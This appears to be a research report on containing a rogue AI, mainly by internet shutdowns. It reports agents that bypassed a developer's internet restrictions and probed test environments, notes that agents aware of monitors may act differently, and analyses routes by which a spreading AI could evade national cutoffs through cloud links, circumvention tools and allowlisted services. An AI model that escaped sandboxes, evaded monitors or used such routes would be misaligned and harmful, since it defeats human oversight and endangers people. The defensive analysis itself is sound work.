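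The broadest pause followed an incident on September 20, when an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, broadly defined. An agent needs tools to run commands or contact other computers, so this removes its means of acting but leaves the model intact. As worded, the pause did not cover less capable models or uses of the top models without tools.

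Developers can evidently halt their own work for weeks when they choose to, but each of them decided what to pause and when to resume, and that decision can turn out badly. On July 7, OpenAI restarted its tests two days after discovering a break-in, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

### How much faster detection could become

The longest delays happened where nobody was watching the agents live. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use of its leading models and on their main training runs, which left some runs unmonitored. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally it checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since introduced a program that looks for attempts to probe or leave a test environment, blocks them before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

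Automatic review, if it works, could cut a delay of weeks to seconds. OpenAI tested its automatic reviewer on records of the Hugging Face attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined. But these were preliminary experiments by the developer on an attack it already understood, and the agents did not know this reviewer was there. An agent that expects a reviewer may behave differently. Understanding why an agent misbehaved will still be slow, and METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

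Faster detection would help most where the developer can still switch the agent off, as it could in every well-documented case here. OpenAI and Anthropic could end the runs themselves, and Hugging Face controlled the machines under attack. Nobody had to cut the power, force a data center to close or order an internet provider to disconnect a customer, so the incidents are much better evidence about detection and attribution than about forced disconnection. The agents were also trying to pass a test, and Anthropic found no case in which Claude had copied itself elsewhere. If an agent had moved to a stranger's server, the kind of cleanup that took OpenAI ten days would probably have taken longer.

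## Network engineering: why the internet is hard to split quickly

In the best-documented incidents of 2026, a developer or a victim could stop the agents by switching off something they owned. Nobody could do that if copies of a rogue AI were running on other people's machines in dozens of countries. One proposal for such an emergency is to shut down the network the copies share.

Vermeer's RAND paper assumes an AI that threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. It considers only measures that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. One of them is to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space, which he also thinks is unlikely to be viable. An internet shutdown could work through BGP, DNS or the physical connections between networks, and a government could try all three at once.

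### Withdrawing routes at the largest providers

A Tier 1 network is a transit provider that can reach the whole internet without paying another provider. It exchanges traffic with the other Tier 1 networks for free, and smaller networks pay it to carry theirs. There is no published list, but the main ones are easy to guess from rankings by number of customers. *I Accidentally the Whole Internet* (2016) cites an estimate of about 10 to 20, all linked to each other.

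Vermeer expects that almost the entire internet would become unreachable if every Tier 1 provider withdrew all its routes at nearly the same moment. Cutting the last connections would require every other autonomous system to withdraw its routes too. He puts the total number of autonomous systems at about 200,000, but The ISP Column (2025), a column on internet engineering, found only 83,739 in the routing table on May 8, 2025. Even that is far too many networks to contact in an emergency, so the plan depends on whether withdrawals by the largest providers would be enough.

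Once the providers act, the change should spread quickly. APNIC's *BGP updates in 2025* (2026) found that a changed IPv4 route takes 20 to 45 seconds on average to settle. Much of this delay is deliberate, because routers commonly hold back updates for 27 to 30 seconds so that brief fluctuations don't flood their neighbors.

That average comes from ordinary days, when APNIC's measuring point records roughly 18,000 to 25,000 withdrawals. The IPv4 table has more than a million entries. Withdrawing them all at once would equal six to eight weeks of ordinary withdrawals, and routers would also announce any alternative paths they found. Routing could therefore take much longer than 45 seconds to settle.

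Even so, most of the delay would probably come before engineers changed any router settings. Vermeer thinks most Tier 1 providers are outside the United States, so the US government would have to persuade or compel foreign companies to disconnect their customers at the same time as American companies did. Monitoring systems would detect routing changes on this scale and might automatically reverse or filter them. If only the American providers took part, they might isolate the United States, but networks elsewhere could still reach each other.

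Providers could make the outage harder to escape by continuing to announce routes that their neighbors have withdrawn, as CenturyLink did by accident during a major outage in 2020. Other networks would then keep sending the failed provider traffic that never arrives, instead of switching to another path. This still requires the provider's cooperation.

Vermeer also considers bypassing the providers by revoking their certificates, which other networks can use to check their routing announcements. The certificate system depends on five regional registries, including APNIC. Networks that checked the certificates would reject the providers' routes, but few networks would notice the change. In a 2022 survey of participants in a routing-security program, only 15 percent had reviewed or tested an early version of the protocol that performs these checks, and they were probably more interested in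 security than most operators.

### What would still work without them

The BGP plan assumes that stopping the Tier 1 providers stops the traffic. Vermeer doubts this, because a capable AI might set up new routes through smaller networks it controlled. Research on the internet's structure points to a simpler problem: many alternative routes already exist.

Some of this research makes the internet look fragile. *Redundancy and Robustness of the AS-level Internet topology and its models*, an older analysis, reports that removing only a few of the best-connected networks can break up the internet. *Few Throats to Choke* (2018) reports that 30 key networks covered about 90 percent of the paths to popular websites. The result held for lists of between 10 and 200 sites, and for foreign sites popular in China, Iran and Pakistan. A government could telephone 30 companies in an afternoon, but shutting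 down their networks would not stop all of that traffic. The 90 percent figure describes where traffic goes while those networks are working, and some of it would take other routes if they were shut down.

*Cloud Provider Connectivity in the Flat Internet* (2020) modeled the internet using the identified neighbors of the major cloud companies and inferences about which networks carry traffic for which others. It then removed the Tier 1 networks and the Tier 2 networks, the large regional providers below them. In the model, the cloud companies could still reach more than 76 percent of networks, which was more than almost any other network could reach. APNIC's *Unpacking a flattened Internet* (2020) explains the count with a toy example, in which a cloud company's announcement normally reaches eight networks but reaches only three once the big providers stop passing it on.

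Vermeer's estimate that nearly everything would become unreachable is therefore probably too high for a rogue AI on rented cloud servers. It could still reach about three-quarters of networks without any clever rerouting. A hospital that buys its connection from a single transit provider could lose all connectivity. The shutdown would hurt such organizations more than the places best suited to running an AI.

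The model counts a network as reachable if any path to it exists, even a narrow one, so the surviving links might be badly overloaded. The model is also six years old. *The (thin) Bridges of AS Connectivity* (Fontugne, Shah and Aben, 2017) analysed 14 years of routing data and found that Tier 1 networks had kept a strong position even as other networks connected more directly. Still, reliance on Tier 1 networks has generally declined. *Topological Trends of Internet Content Providers* (2012) already described large content companies using exchange points to depend less on them. By January 2026, APNIC considered transit "just not so critical" for delivering services to users, because the networks that serve homes and phones connect directly to the content and cloud companies.

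Many of these direct connections are private interconnections, in which two companies run a cable between their own routers instead of connecting through an exchange point's shared equipment. Amazon, Microsoft and Google link their clouds to each other on every populated continent, often in the same cities. Business customers can also rent private links between clouds for a few hundred dollars a month. A private link keeps working if an exchange point or a Tier 1 provider shuts down, but the company at either end can switch it off. If a rogue AI runs in the cloud, it may therefore be better to disconnect it through a handful of cloud companies than through 20 transit providers. The cloud companies could also suspend the accounts the AI uses, if they knew which ones those were.

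### Stopping the root servers

Vermeer thinks DNS might be the easier target. The US government would need to control all 12 root server operators, and the three based abroad are in friendly countries: Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. The operators could turn the servers off or make them give false answers. They would have to do this at nearly 2,000 sites, because each root server has many copies around the world, but they can presumably manage most copies centrally.

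Vermeer estimates that most lookups would fail only after about a day, because other servers store the answers. Some network administrators also keep their own copy of the root servers' file and could continue to use it. A day is too long against a worm that doubles every hour, which could infect half of its targets while most names still worked.

The plan also assumes that the AI needs domain names. Vermeer considers this particularly unrealistic, because a capable AI could store numerical addresses in advance or find old DNS records. He calls DNS "a solution to a human problem". That may be less true of current agents, which often work through ordinary web services. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, the agents fetched their commands from a public dataset, and without DNS a program that looks up such a site by name would eventually stop finding it. But an agent needs only a short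 list of addresses to continue, while everyone else would lose email, websites and many of the systems that deliver security updates.

### Disconnecting exchange points and cables

The effect of pulling out cables does not depend on whether an AI can manage without BGP or DNS, but the work requires far more people. PeeringDB, a database in which networks list their connections, includes over 1,000 exchange points with more than one network attached, and there are also about 600 submarine cables. Vermeer describes thousands of people disconnecting cables at hundreds of sites, after nearly every country has agreed, and concludes that nobody could finish the job quickly enough to be useful. Explosives or power cuts would be quicker at each site, but there are probably too many sites to destroy without foreign help.

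Vermeer sees more promise in a partial version. He estimates that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchange points and important groups of submarine cables would disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic. Many large exchanges are concentrated in a few buildings, which makes them easier to find. But a major exchange has many redundant connections and may have no central point to disable. Its members can also often fall back on transit providers or private interconnections. Vermeer gives no timetable. The time would depend mostly on how quickly foreign governments and building owners agreed, unless they had made arrangements beforehand.

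Vermeer cites an estimate that probably overstates how much internet traffic passes through one Virginia county, which makes the internet look easier to split than it is. The estimate is that 50 to 70 percent of all internet traffic in 2016 passed through data centers in Loudoun County. AFP's *In Data Center Alley, AI sows building boom, doubts* (2025) repeated the 70 percent figure in December 2025. But *Does 70% of the World's Internet Traffic Flow Through Virginia?* (Stronge, 2019) pointed out that only 23 percent of the world's international internet capacity connected to the United States at all. The Washington area accounted for about 9 percent of the American part.

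Stronge, chief research officer at the telecommunications research firm TeleGeography, repeated his objection in Cardinal News (2025), a Virginia news site. He said that the American share of international bandwidth use had fallen from 30 percent in 2019 to 25 percent in 2024, and that Miami, New York and Los Angeles all had more international circuits than Washington. These figures make the 70 percent claim implausible, but they do not provide a correct number because they measure only links between countries, and much traffic never crosses a border.

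Northern Virginia matters more for its computers than for the traffic passing through it. The region has 13 percent of the world's data center capacity, according to a report by the state legislature's research staff, cited by Cardinal News. Cutting it off could deprive a rogue AI of many servers, as well as the businesses that rent them, but it wouldn't come close to halving the world's internet.

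### Two gateways or two hundred

Isolating one country is a smaller job, and its difficulty depends on how many networks connect that country to others. Suppose a government orders all of them to disconnect, and each independently has a 99 percent chance of complying on time. The chance that all of them comply is 98 percent with two networks but only 13 percent with 200. An official can call two operators and check the result within minutes. With 200, somebody first has to compile the list, and one forgotten link may be enough to keep copies of the AI on both sides of the border in contact.

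A simple count of gateways can mislead because some are much more important than others. *Quantifying Nations Exposure to Traffic Observation and Selective Tampering* (2021) compares two ways of weighing them. The first, developed by Leyba and colleagues, measures the fraction of a country's international paths that each border network (a network registered in the country with a neighbor registered abroad) could intercept. The second measures the fraction of the country's addresses that a network serves, which gives more weight to providers with many users. A country could have hundreds of border networks, with a few of them serving most of the population. Shutting down those few would quickly take most households offline but might miss a data center with its own foreign connection, where a large model would be more likely to run.

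A government can also plan for isolation. *The geopolitics behind the routes data travels* (2019) found that most Middle Eastern countries had centralized their domestic networks to control users. Iran had instead kept its internal connections robust and well distributed while retaining the ability to cut itself off from the rest of the world, which its government has done. Domestic services can continue during such a cutoff, which reduces the damage at home, but copies of a rogue AI inside the country could also keep communicating with each other.

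Damage to one building can disrupt a country's internet if its infrastructure is concentrated. On July 7, 2025, a fire in the Ramses Central building in Cairo, a telecommunications hub, killed four people and seriously disrupted Egypt's internet and phone services, and the stock exchange suspended trading. APNIC traced the resulting disturbance in the worldwide routing table to four Egyptian networks. The effect on routing elsewhere was small, as expected for a country that lay on only 0.12 percent of the paths in *Few Throats to Choke*. Russia lay on 11 percent and China on 7 percent, so isolating either of them could force much more foreign traffic onto other routes.

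### How much a partial cut would slow a campaign

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has already spread around the world. He recommends planning with other countries and, above all, preventing the situation from arising. He has slightly more hope for defensive AI programs, which might occupy the computers a rogue AI needs or find and delete its copies. But these programs are speculative and could get out of control. They would also have to spread over the same networks, so in his outline of a combined response they could go out before the internet is shut down.

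Vermeer's conclusion is convincing for a complete global shutdown that the United States imposes alone. A partial cut needs to achieve less, and Vermeer himself expects that disabling the main exchanges and cables would seriously impede an AI's spread and coordination. How much a partial cut helps depends on what data the AI needs to send.

The model in the worm experiment by Guan and colleagues fitted on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The table shows how long it would take to copy an 80-gigabyte file, a hypothetical one-terabyte (1,000-gigabyte) model and a one-kilobyte instruction at different connection speeds, with no other traffic on the connection.

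| Speed available | 1-kilobyte instruction | 80-gigabyte model | 1-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | Instant | 11 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | Instant | 1.8 hours | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | Instant | 18 hours | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | Less than a hundredth of a second | 7 days | 3 months |

Suppose an agent needs a day to find and break into its next machine, and then copies the 80-gigabyte model there. At one gigabit per second, copying adds less than 1 percent to the cycle. At 10 megabits per second, it adds about 75 percent, so the campaign spreads much more slowly. Copying the terabyte model at that speed takes nine times as long as the break-in. By slowing connections, responders would gain days without cutting every path, if they acted before the model had reached every region.

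The gain would be much smaller if the AI could avoid long-distance copying. Machines in the same data center can exchange files over local links that a cut between continents doesn't touch. If the model is openly available, the AI may find a copy nearby. It may also leave the weights where they are and send only queries and commands, as most machines did in Guan and colleagues' experiment. A one-megabit-per-second connection can carry more than a hundred one-kilobyte instructions each second. People restoring hospital systems or sending out software repairs may need to move gigabytes over the same damaged network, so a cut that leaves only slow connections could delay them more than it delays the AI.

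## Measured national shutdowns: how they were done and how long they took

Several governments have cut their countries off from the internet, usually to stop protesters from communicating, and researchers abroad have timed the process. These shutdowns are the closest thing to a full-scale test of isolating a country during a rogue AI campaign. All times in this section are in UTC.

### Seeing a shutdown from outside

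Researchers mainly rely on four signals to measure shutdowns. The first is BGP data. Public collectors record which routes networks announce, and IODA, a monitoring project at Georgia Tech, compares these records every five minutes, according to IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026). The data clearly shows when a country withdraws its routes, but it looks normal if the country's providers keep announcing routes and discard the traffic.

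Active probing can detect discarded traffic. IODA pings devices in about 4.2 million blocks of 256 addresses at least once every ten minutes and records which blocks answer. A missing reply doesn't prove there is an outage, because a firewall may block the ping or the address may be unused.

Traffic volumes are closer to what people experience. Cloudflare, which delivers websites for millions of customers, and Kentik, which analyses traffic records from many networks, can see how much data a country exchanges with the rest of the world. But each sees only part of the traffic, and national totals can hide a cut in one city.

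The fourth signal comes from a network telescope, a large range of unused addresses. Nobody has a good reason to contact these addresses, so most of the traffic they receive comes from misconfigured equipment, the side effects of attacks and infected machines scanning for new targets. If this traffic suddenly stops arriving from a country, the country's outgoing connections have probably failed. A large attack can distort the signal, especially for a country with few addresses.

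Internet-wide scans can be badly wrong. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) examined records from the scanning company Censys, which appeared to show about 3.6 times as many Iranian machines online after each of the country's 2026 shutdowns as before the first. Most of the extra machines did not exist; equipment at Iran's border was sending false replies, even for addresses that cannot belong to any single machine. Censys also keeps machines on its list for up to 72 hours after they stop replying, so a sudden cut can look gradual and seem to start a day or two late.

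A government checking whether another country had disconnected would therefore need to compare several signals. It would also need people inside the country, because these signals show connections to the global internet and reveal little about domestic networks.

### Egypt and Libya: from withdrawn routes to filtered traffic

Egypt had about 23 million internet users when its government ordered a shutdown in January 2011. *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, 2013) reconstructs the shutdown almost minute by minute. At 20:00 on January 27, the global routing table contained 2,928 blocks of Egyptian IPv4 addresses. The first 15 disappeared at 20:24, and over the next two hours the total rose to 236. Starting at 22:12, providers withdrew roughly 2,500 more in about 20 minutes.

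By 23:30 only 176 blocks were left, or 6 percent. *Connectivity status for Egypt* (Labovitz, 2011), a message to a mailing list for network operators, reported that traffic had fallen to "a handful of megabits". The shutdown was unusually easy for the government because a few large providers carried most international traffic, and most undersea cable circuits led to the state telecom company's Ramses building.

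Even so, the shutdown was incomplete. One provider kept all 83 of its address blocks online for four days before withdrawing them on January 31, possibly because its customers included the stock exchange and major banks. Some blocks stayed reachable through foreign networks, and the few IPv6 routes stayed up throughout, probably because nobody had thought of them. Reconnection was about as fast as disconnection. The first routes returned at 09:29 on February 2, and more than 2,500 were back by 09:56.

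Libya changed its shutdown technique within two weeks. On February 18, 2011, its traffic disappeared for about an hour and a half while its routes stayed up, which Dainotti and colleagues interpret as a test of firewall blocking. Later that night, the state telecom company withdrew its 12 address blocks within a few minutes. It withdrew them again the next night and restored them after an hour, but traffic stayed down until morning, presumably because a filter was now blocking it. In the third shutdown, which began on March 3 and lasted nearly four days, Libya withdrew no routes.

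Filtering takes more preparation than withdrawing a route, but it lets a government choose what to leave connected. A few Libyan networks still sent a small amount of traffic during the third shutdown, perhaps because the government wanted to keep some sites online.

### Iran's changing methods, 2019 to 2025

Iran imposed a near-complete shutdown from the evening of November 16, 2019, to the morning of November 21. IODA describes route withdrawal as the main method and found that individual providers disconnected at very different times. However, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that about 85 percent of Iran's allocated address blocks were still in the routing table on November 17. The share fell to 62 percent by November 20 and 55 percent by November 21.

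Route withdrawals therefore can't explain most of the early loss of access. Some providers must have been blocking traffic while leaving their routes in place. *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026), an analysis of Kentik's data, also describes this mixture of withdrawn routes and blocked traffic. Three years later the government used a narrower measure, shutting down mobile networks every evening for 13 days while fixed lines kept working.

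In June 2025, during its war with Israel, Iran cut the whole country off without withdrawing its routes. Traffic fell by as much as 97 percent from June 18, according to *Iran* (2026), a joint technical report from the digital-rights project Filterwatch. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) describes a central filter at the border that falsified DNS answers, allowed only approved protocols and inspected packet contents.

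The government said it was defending against cyberattacks, which makes this the closest of these cases to a shutdown aimed at hostile software. The measurements cover only connectivity, so they don't show whether the shutdown stopped any attacks. Aceto and colleagues report that millions of people got past the filter and kept partial access to the global internet with tools for getting around censorship. A capable AI agent could presumably learn to use the same tools.

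### January 8, 2026

Iran connects to the global internet through two gateways. The state-run Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC) carries the vast majority of traffic, and a research institute called IPM mainly serves universities. The government controls TIC's gateway, so it can disconnect dozens of networks without asking each operator to act.

At 11:42 on January 8, TIC began withdrawing its IPv6 routes. Most people would hardly have noticed, because IPv6 made up less than 1 percent of the traffic entering Iran, according to Kentik's data. IPv4 traffic began to collapse almost five hours later, at 16:30 (8 p.m. in Tehran). *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* (Belson, 2026), which uses Cloudflare's data, reports that IPv4 traffic fell by nearly 90 percent in the first half hour but took until about 18:45 to reach effectively zero.

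At 19:00, TIC disconnected from some of its foreign transit providers, including Russia's Rostelecom, and from every network it exchanged traffic with for free. IODA still found 98.14 percent of Iran's routed IPv4 space in the global routing table. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka attribute the loss of traffic to null routing at TIC's gateway. By leaving the routes in place, the government could later restore access for selected users and services.

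Estimates of how much connectivity remained depend on the method. About 3 percent of IODA's probes got an answer, which could reflect approved users, border equipment or measurement error. In a weekly ping survey by the address-data company IPinfo, the number of responding addresses fell to about 0.5 percent of the previous week's, according to Heywood and Martins (2026), in *Iran's internet has collapsed twice this year. Here's what we measured*. Cloudflare's traffic from Iran on January 9 was below 0.01 percent of its earlier peaks. These figures are compatible, since a router can answer a ping while nobody behind it is using the internet.

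The cut also disabled much that Iran had kept running in June, including its domestic network, landlines and the SIM cards that gave privileged users unrestricted access. Filterwatch's *Total Blackout* (2026) calls the shutdown a calculated operation, because the IPv6 withdrawals came hours earlier. IODA cites a report that it looked rushed, because it took down services that the government normally protects. Both could be true if engineers prepared the border cut carefully but then had too little time to exempt the services that the government needed. A country without Iran's practice would probably make more such mistakes.

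Access briefly began to return on January 18. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka date the end of the shutdown to January 25, and IODA's probing signal recovered strongly over the next two days. By the week of January 26, almost as many addresses answered IPinfo's pings as before the shutdown. But Aceto and colleagues cite data showing traffic at only 25 percent of its previous level, because the government still blocked most foreign services.

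### The wartime shutdown, February 28 to May 26

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, and IODA recorded the country losing its connection to the global internet from about 07:00 that day. Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026) reports that the cut came in two stages and left traffic on the three main operators close to zero. Connectivity was about 1 percent of normal after 24 hours, according to monitoring data cited by Aceto and colleagues. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka date the shutdown from March 1, when Censys recorded the main collapse, but they also found signs of a partial cut the day before.

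This time the domestic network kept working. The pattern of failures after March 1 suggested that some later disruptions may instead have come from physical damage to shared infrastructure.

Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka tracked the shutdown by probing one address in each of 4,417 Iranian address blocks from Istanbul, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Singapore and New York. Over 18 days in April, between 96.5 and 97.4 percent of the blocks silently dropped the probes. The machines that stayed reachable included parts of the mobile network, the state backbone and TIC's gateway.

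Other apparent survivors had never depended on the gateway. About 98 percent of the observed routes to ArvanCloud, an Iranian cloud company, led through foreign sites. The video company SabaIdea used a foreign delivery network for 5 of its 15 address blocks, and those five stayed reachable while the others became unreachable. TIC could not null-route them without disrupting the delivery network's other customers. Some of the machines answering at such addresses may have been outside Iran. A rogue AI using a domestic company's cloud account could therefore keep running on foreign servers after a border cut.

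Access partly returned on May 26. Within a window of about 18 hours, the share of address blocks that answered rose from roughly 2 percent to 10.5 percent at all five locations, while the share of blocks in the routing table changed by only 0.2 percentage points. Most blocks still didn't answer, but the survey tested one address in each, so it cannot show how many people were back online.

### Hours to execute, years to prepare

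In the table, a dash marks a missing figure. The times run from the start of the main drop, and the last column gives the number of days until at least partial restoration.

| Country and start date | Technique | Time to near-zero traffic | Residual connectivity | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, January 27, 2011 | Route withdrawal by providers | About 20 minutes for most routes | 6% of address blocks still announced | 5.5 days |
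| Libya, February 18, 2011 | Route withdrawal by the state provider | A few minutes | 1 of 13 address blocks still announced | Overnight |
| Libya, March 3, 2011 | Packet filtering | — | Traffic from a few small networks | Nearly 4 days |
| Iran, November 16, 2019 | Route withdrawal and blocking, operator by operator | — | Domestic network and limited foreign access | About 5 days |
| Iran, June 18, 2025 | Filtering at the border | — | 3% of traffic at the lowest point | About 4 days |
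| Afghanistan, September 29, 2025 | — | — | — | About 2 days |
| Iran, January 8, 2026 | Null routing at the border | 2 hours 15 minutes | About 3% of probes answered | 17 days |
| Iran, February 28, 2026 | Null routing at the border | Within a day, in two stages | About 1% of normal after 24 hours | 87 days |

Two hours and 15 minutes would be fast enough against many campaigns. One that doubled every hour would grow almost fivefold in that time, and one that doubled daily would grow by about 7 percent. But the times in the table start when traffic begins to fall, so they leave out most of the time spent deciding. Iran's protests began on December 28, eleven days before the nationwide cut, and a campaign that doubled daily would grow about 2,000-fold over that period. Much of that delay was probably political, since the government had shown in June that it could cut the country off.

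Iran spent years preparing and was already building its domestic network in 2012. It also seems to have made smaller cuts before the large one. Local disruptions began on December 29. By the evening of December 31, a newer web protocol's share of requests on the mobile operator IranCell had fallen from as much as 40 percent to 5 percent, which one anti-censorship group took as a sign of stricter filtering. Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) divides the operation into four phases.

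Other governments also began with smaller steps. Libya appears to have tested its firewall hours before its first overnight cut. Afghanistan's Taliban government cut fiber-optic connections in several provinces in mid-September 2025, about two weeks before it shut down the internet nationwide. Egypt may have needed less preparation, but the time between the order and the cut is uncertain. *Chocolatine* (2019), a paper on detecting outages from background traffic, dates the order to January 25, two days before the cut. Dainotti and colleagues date it slightly later.

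Once the equipment and chain of command exist, a government can respond much faster. Iran's second shutdown of 2026 came seven weeks after the first and began on the day of the airstrikes. A country without a central filter would have to ask each provider to withdraw its routes or block traffic. Egypt did most of this in 20 minutes, but it had only six main networks, and its government dominated the infrastructure. The times in the table are therefore close to a best case, and a country with hundreds of international connections would probably take longer.

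### What happened to infected machines inside Egypt

When Egypt shut down its internet, many computers in the country appeared to be already infected with Conficker, a worm that scans for new victims without waiting for instructions. Dainotti and colleagues found that some of these machines kept sending probes abroad during the shutdown, partly because withdrawing routes does not block outgoing packets.

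A botnet, a group of infected machines under one controller, began a worldwide scan on January 31, but its Egyptian machines apparently could not receive the order. They joined soon after Egypt reconnected on February 2, and the country's background traffic rose well above its level before the shutdown.

An AI agent that depends on a model or controller abroad would probably stop, as the botnet's machines did. A copy with its own weights and computing power would be more like Conficker, and could keep attacking any domestic machine it could reach. It could also infect machines abroad if, like Slammer, it could spread without receiving replies. Null routing at the border seems better at stopping outgoing packets. IODA's telescope recorded a sudden drop in background traffic from Iran on January 8.

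Neither method prevents an AI from spreading within the country. Iran's domestic network stayed up for most users in November 2019, in June 2025 and during the wartime shutdown, so copies of an AI could have kept using it. The first phase of the January shutdown would have obstructed them much more, but it also cut off the phones and domestic services that people would need to organize a cleanup.

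Defenders against an AI would also need a more complete shutdown than these governments did. Taking most people offline is enough to disrupt a protest, but a few percent of remaining connectivity could keep copies of an AI in contact across the border.

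## Networks built for isolation, and the links that remain

Iran's domestic internet could keep running through an 87-day shutdown because the government had spent more than a decade preparing for one. Russia and China have also built ways to filter or cut their foreign connections. All three governments mainly wanted to control what people read and write, but isolating a country from a rogue AI poses a similar engineering problem. The country has to cut its foreign connections while keeping its banks and hospitals running.

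### What has to work inside the border

A government can disconnect quickly only if it controls the gateways that carry foreign traffic. Keeping domestic services running afterwards is harder, because many depend on infrastructure abroad. For example, a local shop's website may run on a foreign cloud. Two local internet providers may exchange traffic only in Frankfurt, in which case they need a domestic exchange point to reach each other after a cut.

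Providers also need DNS servers that can find domestic websites without asking a root server abroad. They can save a copy of the root servers' file, but its digital signatures expire after about two weeks. Servers that check signatures will then reject the file unless someone inside the country signs a new one or the operators turn off the checks.

Websites prove their identity to browsers with certificates, which usually come from a few foreign issuers. Many certificates last 90 days, so nearly all of those in use when an 87-day shutdown began would expire before it ended unless their owners could renew them. Russia set up its own issuer in 2022, after foreign companies stopped serving sanctioned organizations, but the main foreign browsers don't trust it. One risk is that a government that controls a trusted issuer can impersonate websites and read encrypted traffic.

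Card payments need a domestic processor. When Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian business in 2022, cards that Russian banks had already issued still worked inside the country because a national system processed the payments. A disconnected country also needs domestic copies of software updates. These matter more in an AI emergency than in a political shutdown, because responders need to fix the flaws the AI exploits. Some fixes may come from abroad, so responders need a controlled way to bring them in.

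### Iran: two gateways and a list of exceptions

In 2012, Madory and a colleague mapped Iran's domestic network, the National Information Network, from servers inside the country. They found that Iranian networks were passing each other traffic for private addresses, which the public internet does not route. A computer abroad therefore can't open a connection to a machine that has only a private address. But an AI that took over a machine connected to both the domestic network and the public internet could reach the other machines through it.

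According to Filterwatch, the authorities deliberately cut this network in January 2026, so its failure is weak evidence of whether it can survive isolation. The report also describes a messaging app that hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps millions, used over domestic infrastructure that had stayed up. Some servers and local connections probably kept working while most people lost the services they normally used.

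The Supreme National Security Council gave the order to TIC, which runs the main gateway. Even in this centralized system, one operator's chief lost his job, and industry insiders told Filterwatch that he had disagreed about the technical method.

Text messages returned on January 15 and 16, a week after the cut, and domestic platforms such as the ride-hailing app Snapp followed on January 17. The government then allowed selected foreign services through an allowlist, which blocks everything not approved. Early entries included government websites, approved news outlets, banks, shops and some health and education platforms, according to Filterwatch's technical analysis.

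The list soon became a much weaker barrier to software. Aceto and colleagues report that by late January it included Gmail, ChatGPT and GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. An AI agent could use GitHub to receive files or leave messages for other copies of itself. A modern economy would miss these services, so a government would face the same pressure to approve them during an AI emergency.

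In the wartime shutdown, by contrast, the domestic network stayed up. Banking and local platforms worked for at least much of that time, according to Demir's *Iran restores global internet access after months of restrictions* (2026). The government also had a better system of exemptions by then. Officials and loyalists already had privileged SIM cards, and on April 14 the government unveiled "Internet Pro", which sells unrestricted access to approved businesses and individuals, according to IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026). Customers had to prove their identity and needed a special SIM card costing more than 2 million tomans, Filterwatch reports.

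An earlier pilot at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce required merchants to appear in person, register a fixed address and promise not to misuse the connection. An AI agent couldn't meet these requirements, but it could use the connection by breaking into the computer of a merchant who had.

### Russia: filters inside every operator

Russia has many more foreign connections than Iran, and they belong to many operators, so its government put the controls inside the operators' networks. The "sovereign internet" law, in force since November 2019, requires operators to install equipment that can inspect, slow or block traffic. The communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, supplies the equipment and controls it remotely. The law also provides for a national DNS and regular exercises.

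Controlling so many filters remotely lets a regulator apply any rule quickly, even a faulty one. In March 2021, Roskomnadzor slowed Twitter, which used t.co for its short links. The rule apparently matched any domain name containing "t.co", and it also slowed microsoft.com and reddit.com. Engineers writing filters against a rogue AI would have less time to check for such errors.

Officials called the first isolation exercise, in December 2019, a success. Ordinary users noticed nothing, so it can't have cut off the whole country. In June and July 2021, the main operators reportedly tested a physical disconnection. Officials said this also succeeded, and it had little visible effect.

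During a regional test in December 2024, people in Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia lost access to many foreign services for about a day. Most virtual private networks (VPNs), which send traffic through an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere, reportedly failed as well. So did some Russian services, which suggests that they still depended on something outside the region. Russia can evidently isolate a region, but it has not publicly demonstrated a nationwide cut, so it is unknown how long one would take or how much traffic would still get through.

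Since 2025, Russian regions have also repeatedly shut down mobile internet, which officials justify as a defense against drones. In September 2025, the digital ministry published an allowlist of services that should keep working on phones during the shutdowns, including the government services portal, the Yandex search engine, the VK social network, online marketplaces and a state-backed messaging app. Fixed lines generally keep working, so these shutdowns would barely affect an AI in a data center.

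Under rules reported to apply from March 2026, Roskomnadzor can take central control of operators' networks when it sees a threat to their security or stability, and then give operators binding instructions on how to route traffic. This should save much of the time needed to contact each company and persuade it to act. Roskomnadzor would still need a complete list of foreign connections.

### China: selective filtering and a ten-month regional cut

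China's foreign traffic passes through a small number of gateways run by state-owned carriers, historically in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. The filters there, known as the Great Firewall, block selected sites and services but let most business traffic through. They can also act much more broadly, as on August 20, 2025, when forged "reset" messages broke encrypted web connections between China and the rest of the world for 74 minutes. Nobody outside the government knows whether this was a test, a mistake or something else.

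China's longest internet cutoff was in Xinjiang, a region of more than 20 million people. The authorities disconnected it after deadly riots in Urumqi on July 5, 2009, and did not fully restore access until May 14, 2010. Residents could use local websites and, after several months, a few national news sites. For much of this time they could not send text messages or make international calls.

Isolating one region leaves the rest of the country able to help it. While Xinjiang was cut off, banks, software companies and government offices elsewhere in China stayed connected, and people and equipment could still travel to the region. In an AI emergency, engineers might need to travel in with clean machines and make repairs. But people could also leave Xinjiang, and some took trains to neighboring Gansu just to go online. During a rogue AI campaign, a traveler could unknowingly carry out a copy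 of the AI on a laptop.

### Exempted users, private lines and accidents

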